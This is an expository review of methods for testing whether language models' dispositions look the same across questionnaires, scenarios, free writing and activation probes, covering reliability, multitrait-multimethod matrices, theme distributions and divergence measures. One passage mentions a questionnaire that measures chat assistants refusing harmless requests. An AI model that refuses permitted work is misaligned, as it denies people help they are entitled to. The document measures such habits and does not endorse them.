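# Consistency of language model dispositions across elicitation methods and probe formats

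## What it means for a model's tendencies to be consistent

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large body of it. Researchers often describe a model in terms borrowed from human personality, such as being cautious or liking to write about nature. To arrive at these descriptions, they may give the model a questionnaire about itself, present it with a dilemma, let it write freely and count the subjects that come up, or read the numbers inside the network while it runs. The model's tendencies are consistent if these methods lead to the same description of it.

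A model's tendencies can differ depending on how researchers measure them. Suppose a model rates the statement "I avoid unnecessary risks" five out of five on a questionnaire. Given a dilemma about a small firm that can keep a dull contract or put its savings into a new product, it recommends the new product in 14 of 20 runs. Asked for twenty short pieces on any subject, it writes about bridges, moss, old maps and weather, and never mentions risk or caution. Real models show similar differences. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into everyday scenarios for 25 models. The models often rated themselves low on impulsiveness but leaned towards the impulsive option in the scenarios.

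Whether the invented model counts as cautious depends partly on how the terms are defined. A disposition is a model's tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and those conditions are part of the disposition. The term implies nothing about feelings or intentions. An elicitation method is the whole procedure for bringing out and recording a tendency. It consists of the prompt, the answer format, the sampling (how many answers the researcher draws and with how much randomness) and the scoring. A behavioural probe is only the prompt or task. The dilemma about the firm is a behavioural probe, and it becomes an elicitation method when combined with twenty runs and a rule that counts the new product as the risky choice. An activation probe is a simple classifier, regression or direction used to read a property from the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it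 computes while processing text. Prompt format covers the features of a prompt other than the content it asks about, such as wording, option order, answer scale, language and the chat template, which is the markup separating the user's turn from the model's.

### Level, ordering and profile

Two methods can agree in three ways. They can put a model at the same level, such as 80 out of 100 on caution. They can rank a group of models in the same order, from most to least cautious. Or they can give one model the same profile across several traits, so that a model that scores higher on caution than on candour in the questionnaire also does so in the scenarios. Two methods can agree in one of these ways but not another, as these invented scores for three models show.

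| Trait and method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Caution, scenarios | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Candour, questionnaire | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Candour, scenarios | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Humour, questionnaire | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Humour, scenarios | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The models rank A, B, C on caution both times, but every score drops by 30 points. On humour, the group average stays at 15 but the ranking reverses. Each model's profile also changes. All three score higher on caution than on candour in the questionnaire, and higher on candour than on caution in the scenarios, even though their ranking on each of those two traits stays the same.

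Psychologists have long distinguished these senses of consistency in people. *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years* lists rank-order stability, mean-level change and profile stability separately. For example, people on average become more agreeable and conscientious in young adulthood, but this mean-level change doesn't show whether those who were more agreeable than others remain so. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to language models in *Stick to your role!*. They ask whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does (rank-order stability) and whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence ("ipsative", or profile, stability).

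Results for real models show the same distinction. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options and varied the role the model had to play, such as adviser or judge of someone else's conduct. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A model's profile can be much less consistent. *STONIC* (2026), a benchmark that presents the same situations in several answer formats, also compares each model's free-text answers with its answers to a standard values questionnaire. Didenko and colleagues report that the median of 14 such within-model rank correlations was .04, or almost no relation.

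Which sense of consistency matters depends on how the results will be used. A developer with a threshold for acceptable risk-taking needs the level to be consistent, while a buyer choosing between models needs only a consistent ordering. A claim about a single model rests on its level or its profile, since ordering requires more than one model. Level is also the hardest to compare across methods, because a rating of four out of five and a 70% rate of risky choices have no common unit. The table above avoids this problem only by assuming a common scale.

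### Agreement within a method and between methods

Reliability is how closely results agree when someone repeats a measurement with new samples or items. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same disposition. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places the two on a continuum that runs from agreement between maximally similar methods (reliability) to agreement between maximally different ones (validity). Most real comparisons fall in between.

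A measurement without reliability cannot be valid, because noise alone limits how well it can agree with anything. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

so that two perfectly related tendencies, each measured with reliability .50, will show a correlation of only .50. The reverse inference fails. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, put it in the standard way: high reliability is necessary for high validity and is not sufficient.

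A model can give consistent answers while ignoring the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, and five of them returned the same number for every item, including items that contradict one another. Those answers are about as repeatable as possible, but they carry no information about personality. The problem can also be less obvious. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around habits peculiar to chat assistants, such as refusing harmless requests. Its five scales each had a Cronbach's alpha of at least .930 (alpha measures how closely a scale's items vary together, with a maximum of 1), yet the models' scores correlated only .09 on average with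 human ratings of their writing. The human ratings were noisy, but by the formula above, that noise would still have allowed correlations of .55 to .78.

Agreement between methods therefore means more when the methods differ more. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski et al., 2026) measured two traits in 41 models with three questionnaires that shared no sentences. One used original items, one used paraphrases, and one used new items written from a definition of the trait. Across questionnaires, scores for the same trait correlated .84, and scores for different traits only .27. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend on particular sentences. But all three questionnaires rely on the model's description of itself, so the .84 is closer to the reliability end of the continuum.

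The stable ranking that Didenko and colleagues found warrants similar caution. The main run kept the option order fixed, and the option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where a word-based check could identify it. A model that tends to choose second options would have its score raised by the same amount in every role and on every topic, which helps keep a ranking stable. The researchers found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but they no longer have its sample sizes or effect sizes.

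### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's remedy treats every test as a "trait-method unit", meaning that part of the score comes from the trait and part from the method used to measure it. These parts can't be separated with only one trait or only one method, so their multitrait-multimethod matrix needs at least two of each. It shows the correlation between every pair of trait-method units. The matrix below is an invented example for caution and candour across a large panel of models, with reliabilities in brackets.

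| | Caution, questionnaire | Candour, questionnaire | Caution, scenarios | Candour, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | (.90) | | | |
| Candour, questionnaire | .30 | (.88) | | |
| Caution, scenarios | .60 | .10 | (.80) | |
| Candour, scenarios | .12 | .55 | .25 | (.82) |

The bracketed values should be the highest, followed by .60 and .55, where the trait is the same but the method differs. Campbell and Fiske call these the validity diagonal. First, they must be clearly above zero. Second, they should exceed .10 and .12, where both trait and method differ. Third, they should exceed .30 and .25, where different traits share a method, which is a harder test. If caution on the questionnaire correlated more strongly with candour on the questionnaire than with caution in the scenarios, the questionnaire would be contributing more to the scores than caution does. Fourth,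 the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used, which can only be tested with three or more traits.

The invented matrix passes, but many of the real ones in Campbell and Fiske's survey of the psychological literature did not. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

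Correlations have two limits when the respondents are language models. First, they are computed across models, and panels are small, so the estimates are imprecise. With 25 models, the strongest correlation Contreras found between self-rating and human rating, .40 for verbosity, had a 95% interval from −.18 to .70. Second, a correlation does not change when every score on one measure shifts by the same amount. Adding 30 points to every model's questionnaire score for caution would leave the whole correlation matrix unchanged, so researchers who care about the level of a trait have to check it separately.

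### Why two methods may disagree

Suppose the disagreement is there. At least four things could produce it, and each leaves a different trace.

Sampling noise is the first thing to rule out. It doesn't push results in any particular direction, it shrinks as the researcher adds answers or items, and it appears as much when one method is run twice as when two methods are compared. The invented model's 14 bold recommendations out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so it may have no lean at all. More runs of one dilemma would settle the question only for that dilemma. Didenko and colleagues ran their items 30 times or more at temperature zero, the setting that removes most of the randomness, and got nearly the same answer each time. Treating 30 runs of each item as independent would have turned 225 data points into 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5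 times too small.

More sampling does not remove method variance, which is the differences in scores that come from the method rather than the disposition. Method variance can be recognised because it affects scores on different traits. If the invented model simply tends to pick high numbers, it will also give five points to "I enjoy taking chances", and the cells in the matrix that share a method will rise. Method variance also shifts when the format changes but the content stays the same. Jung and colleagues found that the answers of 17 models were acceptably stable when they reworded items or changed the closing punctuation, but much less stable when they reversed the order of the answer options.

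Two methods may also measure different things under one name. The same study paired a sexism questionnaire, which asks for agreement with statements about women, with a count of gendered words in reference letters for male and female candidates. Agreeing with a statement and choosing adjectives for a letter could easily be separate tendencies. If so, each measure should be reliable and agree with others of its kind, and the gap between the two should remain after the researcher adds samples and balances the format. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that, strictly, different operations define different concepts and deserve different names. Campbell and Fiske required only "some convergence, not complete congruence" to keep a single name. Since any failed validation could be explained by saying that the two methods measure different things, researchers who say so should also show that each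 of the two new concepts predicts some behaviour that the other does not.

The remaining possibility is that the tendency itself depends on the situation. The classic evidence comes from a study of children at a summer camp, described in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995). Observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour in five situations, including teasing by a peer, a warning from an adult and a friendly approach from a peer. The researchers then scored each child against the norm for each situation, which removes the effect of everyone being more aggressive when teased. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach. Another child's aggression was highest in response to a peer's friendly approach.

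If such differences were only noise, the correlation between a child's patterns on two sets of occasions would average zero. It averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. Mischel and Shoda therefore describe a person by "if-then" profiles, which record how the person behaves in each situation. Averaging each child's behaviour over the whole summer would have hidden these profiles. A reanalysis of data on 63 college students found that those who called themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their if-then profiles were stable (a correlation near .5), while those of the other students hardly were. Apparently, a self-description can reflect a real pattern even when it seems wrong judged by average behaviour.

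If the invented model really is bold with business plans and careful with medicines, a new batch of scenarios should produce the same split. Because a questionnaire is also a kind of situation, separating this split from method variance requires a judgement about which differences should affect the model's behaviour. Whose money is at stake might reasonably affect its caution, but option order should not. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures the effects of wording and context on one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which compared 15 countries in pairs on traits such as beauty. Rewording the prompt shifted a country's rank by 0.36 places on average. Changing the deployment context, for example to news, shifted it by 1.03 places on the subjective traits, about three times as far, though the rankings in different contexts still correlated .924.

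## Turning open answers into theme distributions and comparing them

Questionnaires produce numbers, but free writing produces only text, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a theme before comparing two sets of answers. A theme distribution records how often each theme from a fixed list appears in a model's answers to one behavioural probe. A comparison of two distributions depends heavily on how the researcher drew up the list, labelled the answers and counted the themes.

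### From replies to theme shares

Researchers collect many replies to the same prompt, settle on a list of themes, label each reply and count how often each theme appears. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a typical case, 20 models each wrote 20 essays after being invited to write about anything, in any style. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct, then recorded each essay's primary theme, tone, form and concrete nouns. With only 20 essays per model, a theme that appears in four of them could have a true share anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

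A person can make the list of themes by reading a sample of the replies and noting the themes that appear. This method is easy to explain and repeat, but anything the person did not foresee goes under "other", and those replies may not share a theme. In a second experiment in *AI Revealed Preferences*, the models got a computer with web search and the same open invitation, and the researchers sorted the sessions into four kinds of activity plus "other". Most of the "other" sessions contained substantial errors because the model was struggling with the tools. Equal shares of "other" for two models would therefore be a sign of similar trouble with the tools rather than similar interests.

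The automatic alternative is a topic model, a statistical program that groups texts by the words they use or by similarity of meaning. The researcher then reads the groups and names them. Alternatively, a language model can read the replies and name the themes itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) did this for 750 metaphors about time in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The labelling model read the replies in batches and added a label whenever a new comparison appeared, but it could not rename or merge labels along the way. Labels were merged afterwards, with a written reason for each merge, which reduced their number from 42 to 37. Each batch mixed replies from all the models under study so that no single model's style would dominate the early labels. When batches are read in sequence, though, an early mistake carries over into every later batch.

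The list of themes has to be the same for both probes, however it was made. Fitting a topic model separately to each set of replies produces two lists, and topic 7 on one has no counterpart on the other.

Some replies compared time to several things, so the 750 metaphors received 1,229 labels. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies but made up only 49.1% of the labels. The shares of replies add up to more than 160%, so they are not a probability distribution and can't be used as they stand in measures that require one.

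Dividing each theme's count by the total number of labels makes the shares sum to one, but it gives more weight to replies with more labels. In another set of 2,150 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled, 50 replies from one model supplied 36.8% of all the labels, because that model answered with long brainstorming lists. Counting only one primary theme per reply avoids this but discards the reply's other themes. A compromise is to split each reply's weight equally among its themes, so that a reply with four themes adds a quarter to each. These choices can give quite different distributions from the same labels, so a study should report which one it used.

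### Cosine similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Write P for the shares on one probe and Q for the shares on the other, with pᵢ and qᵢ for the shares of theme i. Cosine similarity treats the two as arrows in a space with one dimension per theme and measures the angle between them:

cosine(P, Q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²)

With shares, which are never negative, it runs from 0 (no theme in common) to 1 (the same proportions). Jensen-Shannon divergence runs the other way, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no theme in common. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

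JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

A theme with a share of zero adds nothing to its own sum. Suppose a model writes free essays and short stories, each with one theme.

| Theme | Essays (P) | Stories (Q) | pᵢ × qᵢ | Contribution to divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Buildings | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Maps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
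| Weather | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Music | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.605 |

The squared shares sum to 0.38 for the essays and 0.30 for the stories, so the cosine is 0.09 / √(0.38 × 0.30), or about 0.27. The divergence is about 0.61 bits. Its square root, 0.78, is better for mapping several probes because it is a proper distance, meaning that going from one probe to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

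Comparing P and Q with their average keeps the measure finite when a theme is missing from one of them. The older Kullback-Leibler divergence compares P with Q directly, and it becomes infinite if a theme occurs on the first probe but never on the second. This is very common with a few dozen replies per probe, and often due to chance.

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) illustrates what the divergence means with trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. An observer walks in on a random trial and hears one word. The divergence between the words of trials that ended in "guilty" and those that ended in "not guilty" is the average amount by which that word reduces the observer's uncertainty about the verdict. In the invented example, someone who learned the theme of one text and had to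 guess whether it was an essay or a story would be right 85% of the time.

*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many replies from the same source. By its bound, eight replies are enough to tell these two probes apart with at most 5% error, if the observer knows both distributions and weighs the evidence optimally. At a divergence of 0.05 bits, 87 are enough. If the observer instead guesses separately for each reply and takes a majority vote, the sufficient numbers rise to 17 and about 2,400. A small but real divergence can therefore be almost impossible to detect from single replies.

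Cosine squares the shares, so common themes dominate it, whereas a theme that occurs on only one probe adds half its share to the divergence, however rare it is. Suppose that 80% of the texts on each probe are about plants and the other 20% have no themes in common. If that remainder is one theme per probe, the cosine is 0.94 and the divergence is 0.20 bits. If it is ten small themes per probe, the cosine rises to 0.99 while the divergence stays at 0.20. A high cosine with a sizeable divergence therefore usually means that the probes share the leading theme and little else. Cosine also ignores the overall size of the numbers, so it can be used with shares that sum to more than one.

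Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, describe a family of divergences with a parameter, the order, that controls how much weight frequent categories get. Order 1 is the usual Jensen-Shannon divergence. Order 2 is a quarter of the summed squared differences between shares, and they found it the most robust for tracking changes in English vocabulary over two centuries. It could be a reasonable choice for a study focused mainly on a model's favourite subjects.

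### Noise, bias and the choice of list

If two batches of essays from the same model, written to the same prompt, agree at a cosine of only 0.40, then a cosine of 0.27 between two probes falls short of perfect agreement mostly because of sampling noise. To measure this noise, researchers can split the replies to one probe at random into two halves, compare the halves, and average the result over many random splits. The average is a ceiling, since two probes can hardly be expected to agree better with each other than each agrees with itself. The halves contain fewer replies than the full sample, so the comparison between probes should use samples of that size too. This ceiling accounts only for sampling noise, because both halves answer the same prompt and its wording affects their themes equally. A researcher with two paraphrases of the prompt can put one in each half to get a stricter ceiling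 that also reflects the effect of wording.

Divergence also comes out too high in small samples. Two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly, and because divergence cannot be negative, the mismatches do not cancel. We can estimate the size of the bias by writing divergence as the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a small sample tends to look less spread out than its source because it misses rare themes. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the classical result that, with r themes and n replies, the estimated entropy is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Two probes with n replies each make a combined sample of 2n, so the estimated entropy of the average distribution is too low by only half as much. This difference inflates the divergence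 by about (r − 1)/(4n) nats.

With 15 themes and 50 replies per probe, the bias is 0.10 bits, so two probes with identical theme distributions would seem about 0.3 apart on the square-root scale. With 500 replies, the bias falls to 0.01 bits. It shrinks more slowly if new themes keep appearing as the sample grows, as Gerlach and colleagues showed for words.

DeDeo and colleagues correct for the bias by resampling. They draw new samples from the observed counts, measure how much the divergence rises on average, and subtract that rise from the original estimate. They recommend this approach when there are at least as many observations as categories. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, show that the bias also depends on the ratio of the two sample sizes, so comparisons are easier with equal numbers of replies. They also warn against comparing only which items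 occur in each sample. With an open vocabulary, the larger sample always contains items that the smaller one lacks, and the apparent difference persists even for very long texts from the same source.

A permutation test shows whether a divergence is larger than chance would produce. The researcher pools the replies, shuffles the probe labels, recomputes the divergence and repeats this thousands of times. If the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the probes differ. The bias needs no separate correction because the shuffled samples have it too. But the test does not measure the size of the difference, and with thousands of replies even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. The shuffling also has to account for which replies share a prompt. If each probe consists of ten prompts with 50 replies each, shuffling individual replies wrongly treats all 500 as independent.

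None of this checks the theme list itself, which can matter more than everything else. Suppose a second researcher merges plants and weather into one theme, nature. Nature then has a share of 0.5 on both probes. The cosine rises from 0.27 to 0.76 and the divergence falls from 0.61 to 0.30 bits, although the texts are the same. Merging themes can never raise the divergence. DeDeo and colleagues give an exact formula, in which the divergence on the finer list equals the divergence on the coarser one plus the divergence inside the merged theme, weighted by how common that theme is. Here the two parts are almost equal, so about half of the apparent disagreement is over whether the model writes about plants or weather. Since neither list is wrong, a study should report both levels. It should also have a second labeller, preferably of a different kind, label at least a sample of the replies without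 seeing the first set of labels.

A topic model can produce similar topics each time it is run without accurately recovering the true ones. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested latent Dirichlet allocation, a widely used topic model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. They generated 50 artificial collections of 1,000 documents each from ten known topics and fitted the model to each collection 50 times. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. The main exception was a set of topics with no words in common, where the model recovered each topic's ten most probable words well, but not the full word probabilities.

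The result also depended on the similarity measure. On a real collection of newsgroup posts with 20 labelled categories, the topics' leading words were most repeatable at around 20 topics, but their full word distributions were most repeatable at 13, the smallest number tested. The study compared the words that define the topics, not how often each topic occurs, so it doesn't show how much theme shares would vary between fits.

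### Themes that all models share

Even a reliable high cosine similarity between a model's essays and its stories may not be evidence of a tendency particular to that model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models tended to use the same abstract keywords in their free essays. If nearly every model writes about memory in both formats, one model's essays will resemble most other models' stories as well as its own.

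Suppose a panel of models devotes on average 60% of its essays to memory, 20% to nature, 10% to machines and 10% to cities. One model's shares are 60, 30, 5 and 5, and another's are 60, 10, 15 and 15. The cosine between them is 0.93, which is high because both models write mostly about memory. Subtracting the panel average leaves (0, +10, −5, −5) and (0, −10, +5, +5), whose cosine is −1 because the two models differ from the average in opposite directions.

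The average has to be computed separately for each probe, since stories have their own common themes. After subtraction, the models' departures from the average sum to zero, so the correlation between unrelated models will be somewhat negative rather than zero. The departures also depend on which models are in the panel, because adding five models from one developer pulls the average towards that developer's habits. They are smaller than the original shares but just as noisy, so the split-half ceiling will usually be lower and has to be recalculated. Jensen-Shannon divergence is not defined for negative numbers, so the departures have to be compared using cosine similarity or an ordinary correlation.

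A matching test makes the remaining similarity easy to interpret. The test compares each model's departures on the essays with all M models' departures on the stories and picks the most similar. If a model's themes carry over between probes, the best match should be the model itself, which would happen by chance with probability 1 in M. In a panel of 20, guessing yields one correct match on average and four or more less than 2% of the time. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) used a version of this test on moral judgments in six languages. Removing the consensus raised the number of correct matches from 25 to 39 out of 48, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

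The test may confuse two versions of the same model even if both are perfectly consistent. A correct match shows only that no other model came closer, so the similarity may still be modest. It also does not show which features produced the match. A model that tends to answer with lists will have many themes per reply on every probe, and could match itself on that habit alone.

### Topic divergence in *Unequal Voices*

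In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2026) measured how much mentioning a person's identity changes what a model writes about. They gave four open-weight models everyday situations, such as a tenant talking to a landlord or a patient to a doctor. Each prompt described one person as queer (for example, "gay man"), as explicitly not queer ("straight man") or without either label ("man"). They sampled 100 replies per prompt, or 18,600 per model in each of five contexts. To identify themes, they fitted a topic model, BERTopic, separately to each model's replies in each context. The "topic divergence" between two groups is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their theme distributions.

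The queer group differed from both other groups in all 20 combinations of model and context (permutation tests, p < 0.0001). The topics that set the groups apart included pronouns and hormone therapy, which came up in replies about queer people even when the prompt was about a lease or a routine doctor's visit. Unlike in the other contexts, the three groups had many topics in common in letters of recommendation. With samples this large, the differences in content are more informative than their statistical significance.

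Human annotators also confirmed part of the result without a topic model. The researchers removed identity terms from a sample of texts by two of the models and asked three annotators per text to guess whether the person described was queer. Assuming that annotators guess at random when a text contains no clue, the researchers estimated that 38% of Gemma 3 27B's texts about queer people still revealed the identity, compared with 74% of Llama 3.3 70B's.

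Ghosal and colleagues warn that the scores are not comparable across models or contexts because each model and context has its own topic model, so the study cannot show which model changes its subjects most. The groups also differ in size, with about 20 phrases for queer identities and three for unspecified ones. BERTopic needed at least 150 replies to form a topic, so a subject found only in the replies for queer identities could become a topic if it made up little more than 1% of them, while one found only in the replies for unspecified identities had to make up about 8%. The theme list is therefore likely to be finer for queer identities. Drawing equal numbers of replies from each group before fitting the topic model would remove this imbalance, and a study comparing two probes should likewise draw equal numbers from each.

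### The evidence for an "Artificial Hivemind"

In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued that language models converge on the same ideas, and called this an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the replies formed only two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this claim by labelling 750 metaphors from 15 mostly newer models. They also labelled 2,150 replies from 43 of the models in the original project.

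The river appeared in 80.5% of the new replies and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, respectively, and was not the second most common comparison in either set. So one theme dominates, with a long tail of rare ones. This is still strong concentration, but of a different kind, because the models already produce alternatives and a different prompt might elicit them more often.

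The apparent variety of themes depends heavily on how the labels are counted. The researchers measured variety by the effective number of themes, which is the number of equally common themes that would produce the same spread as the observed ones. This was 6.23 over all 1,229 labels. But 132 replies offered a menu of several metaphors, and all of these came from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 replies that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. The river accounted for 85.1% of these replies and the runner-up for 5.2%, so a value near two does not mean there were two main themes. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 appeared only in menus. Much of the tail of less common themes therefore reflects how a few models format their answers, but comparing theme profiles between models would count it as a difference in subject matter.

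Two checks supported the labels. A second reader, which had not seen the labels, named a main comparison that was among those already recorded for 100 of 100 new replies and 96 of 100 original ones, after the researchers matched synonyms. Identical replies in different batches received identical labels in more than 96% of pairs, although these replies were short and mostly easy to label. But both readers were instances of Claude Fable 5, so they could make the same mistakes. There is also no single correct level of detail for the labels. Merging ocean and tide into river, for example, would change the effective number, though river would remain dominant.

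The labels are also relevant to the original paper's main measure of similarity, which was also a cosine, but between embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of single replies. About 61% of pairs of replies to the same prompt had a cosine above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared this with pairs of replies to different prompts, which had a median cosine of about 0.11. That is a low baseline, because any two replies on the same topic will exceed it.

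Schaeffer and colleagues compared the figure with pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was above 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8 when a language model labelled the ideas, compared with 32% when a clustering algorithm did. Same-prompt pairs in the original data thus exceeded 0.8 three times as often as pairs with different ideas under the first labelling, and twice as often under the second. Some convergence remains under both, but its size depends on the labelling. Finer labels would make it look smaller, since they split one idea into several and so count very similar replies as different. Without human answers to the same prompts, we also can't tell whether people would write about rivers any less often.

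The measures also gave different results when the prompt changed. When the models were told to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread over more dimensions, rising from 13.8 to 44.8 by one estimate. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. But the labelling kept an idea only if at least ten of 100 replies expressed it, and the share of replies that fitted no such idea roughly doubled, from 20% to about 40%. Those replies could contain many new ideas that were each too rare to count, or just odd variations on old ones, and the theme list does not show which.

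## Whether free writing, direct questions and choices show the same themes

*Convergent Form, Divergent Voice* (Tenner and Tenner, 2026) compared the themes in 26 models' answers to four prompts. The models came from six developers. Each model answered "Write freely about whatever you want" 25 times, for a total of 650 texts. The other three prompts asked what the model cares about, what it wants, and what one thing it would change about the world. Each model answered each of these 10 times in plain form and 30 times with a prefix such as "Not as an assistant", meant to get past the stock reply that an AI has no feelings, for another 3,120 answers. One of the two listed authors, Lume Tenner, is an instance of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 26 models studied.

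Language models labelled every text using a list of 24 themes drawn from those texts. A text could have several themes. For each model, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its theme distributions on different prompts, then averaged the similarities across models.

| Prompts compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Free writing and each of the three questions | 0.08 to 0.17 |
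| Care and want | 0.82 |
| Care and change | 0.23 |
| Want and change | 0.20 |

The free texts dwelt on small beautiful things, thresholds and relationships. Each theme appeared in the free writing of 14 to 25 of the 26 models, but in the change-the-world answers of at most two. Those answers were mainly about empathy, a felt connection between people, material justice and intellectual humility, which rarely came up in the free texts. Asked what they care about or want, models tended to mention clarity, truth and their own inner workings. Tenner and Tenner conclude that the values a model names depend on the prompt, while its style carries over from one prompt to another.

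### How much of the gap comes from the prompts

Sampling noise can't explain cosines this low. The summary published with the data gives no split-half ceiling, but the care and want questions can serve as a positive control because they mean nearly the same thing, and their answers have a cosine of 0.82. Noise lowers a cosine in much the same way as it lowers a correlation, so the split-half agreement for these two questions must average at least about 0.82. If noise alone lowered the cosine with free writing to 0.17, two batches of one model's free texts would have a cosine of only about 0.04 with each other. That is implausible because most of the models kept returning to the same few themes.

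The answers to the change question were also very repetitive. Claude Opus 4.5 began 19 of its 30 prefixed answers with the same 200 or so characters, and Grok 3 did the same in 20 of 30. This repetition makes the theme shares reliable only for that wording. A paraphrase might bring out a different stock answer that repeats just as often, and one or two versions of each question are too few to tell.

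Free writing differs from the three questions in that it calls for an essay rather than an answer, has no prefix, and doesn't ask about the model. Any of these differences could lower the similarity. But the care and change questions share a prefix and a question-and-answer format, and their similarity is still only 0.23. The most likely explanation is that they ask about different things. A person can consistently care about doing precise work and say they would end hunger if they could.

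Disclaimers may also explain some of this gap. Some models deny caring about anything even with the prefix, but readily answer the change question without it, perhaps because a hypothetical question doesn't require them to claim feelings. GPT-5.4 opened 26 of its 30 prefixed answers about caring with a denial and then listed what it called functional values. If a labeller records the denial as a theme, the care answers get a theme that the change answers lack, even if both express the same values.

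The theme list could also make the prompts look more different than they are, because a list drawn from the texts tends to include themes that suit only one prompt. This one separates truth, which is common in the care answers, from intellectual humility, which is common in the change answers. Merging them into a broader theme of honest thinking would raise the similarity. Labelling the same texts with a list from elsewhere, such as a standard inventory of human values, would show how much of the difference remains.

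More importantly, these cosines are weak evidence about individual models. The agreement between care and want held for every model, so it could come entirely from answers that all models share. A model could also differ from the others in the same direction in both its essays and its answers, even if the cosine between the two is low. The labels are public, so anyone could subtract the panel average for each prompt and run the matching test described earlier. The test might not find much with this list, because when almost no model mentions a theme in its essays, there are hardly any differences to compare.

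Some prompts distinguish between models better than others. On the change question, Claude 3 Opus named empathy and compassion, Opus 4.0 and 4.1 named a felt interconnection, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 named better reasoning and a willingness to be wrong. No other developer's models gave that last answer. None of this showed in the free writing, so a researcher who used only essays would have missed the shift across Claude versions.

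### Whether style carries over

The evidence that style persists is weaker than the evidence that themes differ. Tenner and Tenner list recognisable habits, such as Gemini's descriptions of itself in terms of architecture and substrate, or Grok 4.2's stated dislike of nonsense, but their results show that several of these habits depend on the prompt. Gemini's architectural language appears only in the prefixed care and want answers. Grok 4.2's bluntness is strongest on the care question and absent on the change question. The Japanese aesthetic terms characteristic of Kimi's free writing appear in none of its 120 answers to the three questions.

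Many of these habits recur across 30 runs of one prompt, which shows that they are reliable but not that they carry over to other prompts. The distinction between style and theme is also unclear. "Performance refusal" and "truth/anti-bullshit" are listed as themes, while Sonnet 4.6's refusal to perform and Grok 4.2's dislike of nonsense count as style. If the same feature can be classed as either, part of the contrast between changing themes and lasting style depends on how the researchers sorted the features.

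Some of what looks like a model's own style may be common to models in general. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna and Chadalavada, 2026) scored leading models on 144 personality traits and found all of them systematic, methodical and analytical. The models differed more on traits such as poetic or playful. A consistently methodical tone therefore wouldn't help identify a model. The traits that might help are probably among those most affected by whether the prompt calls for an essay or an answer.

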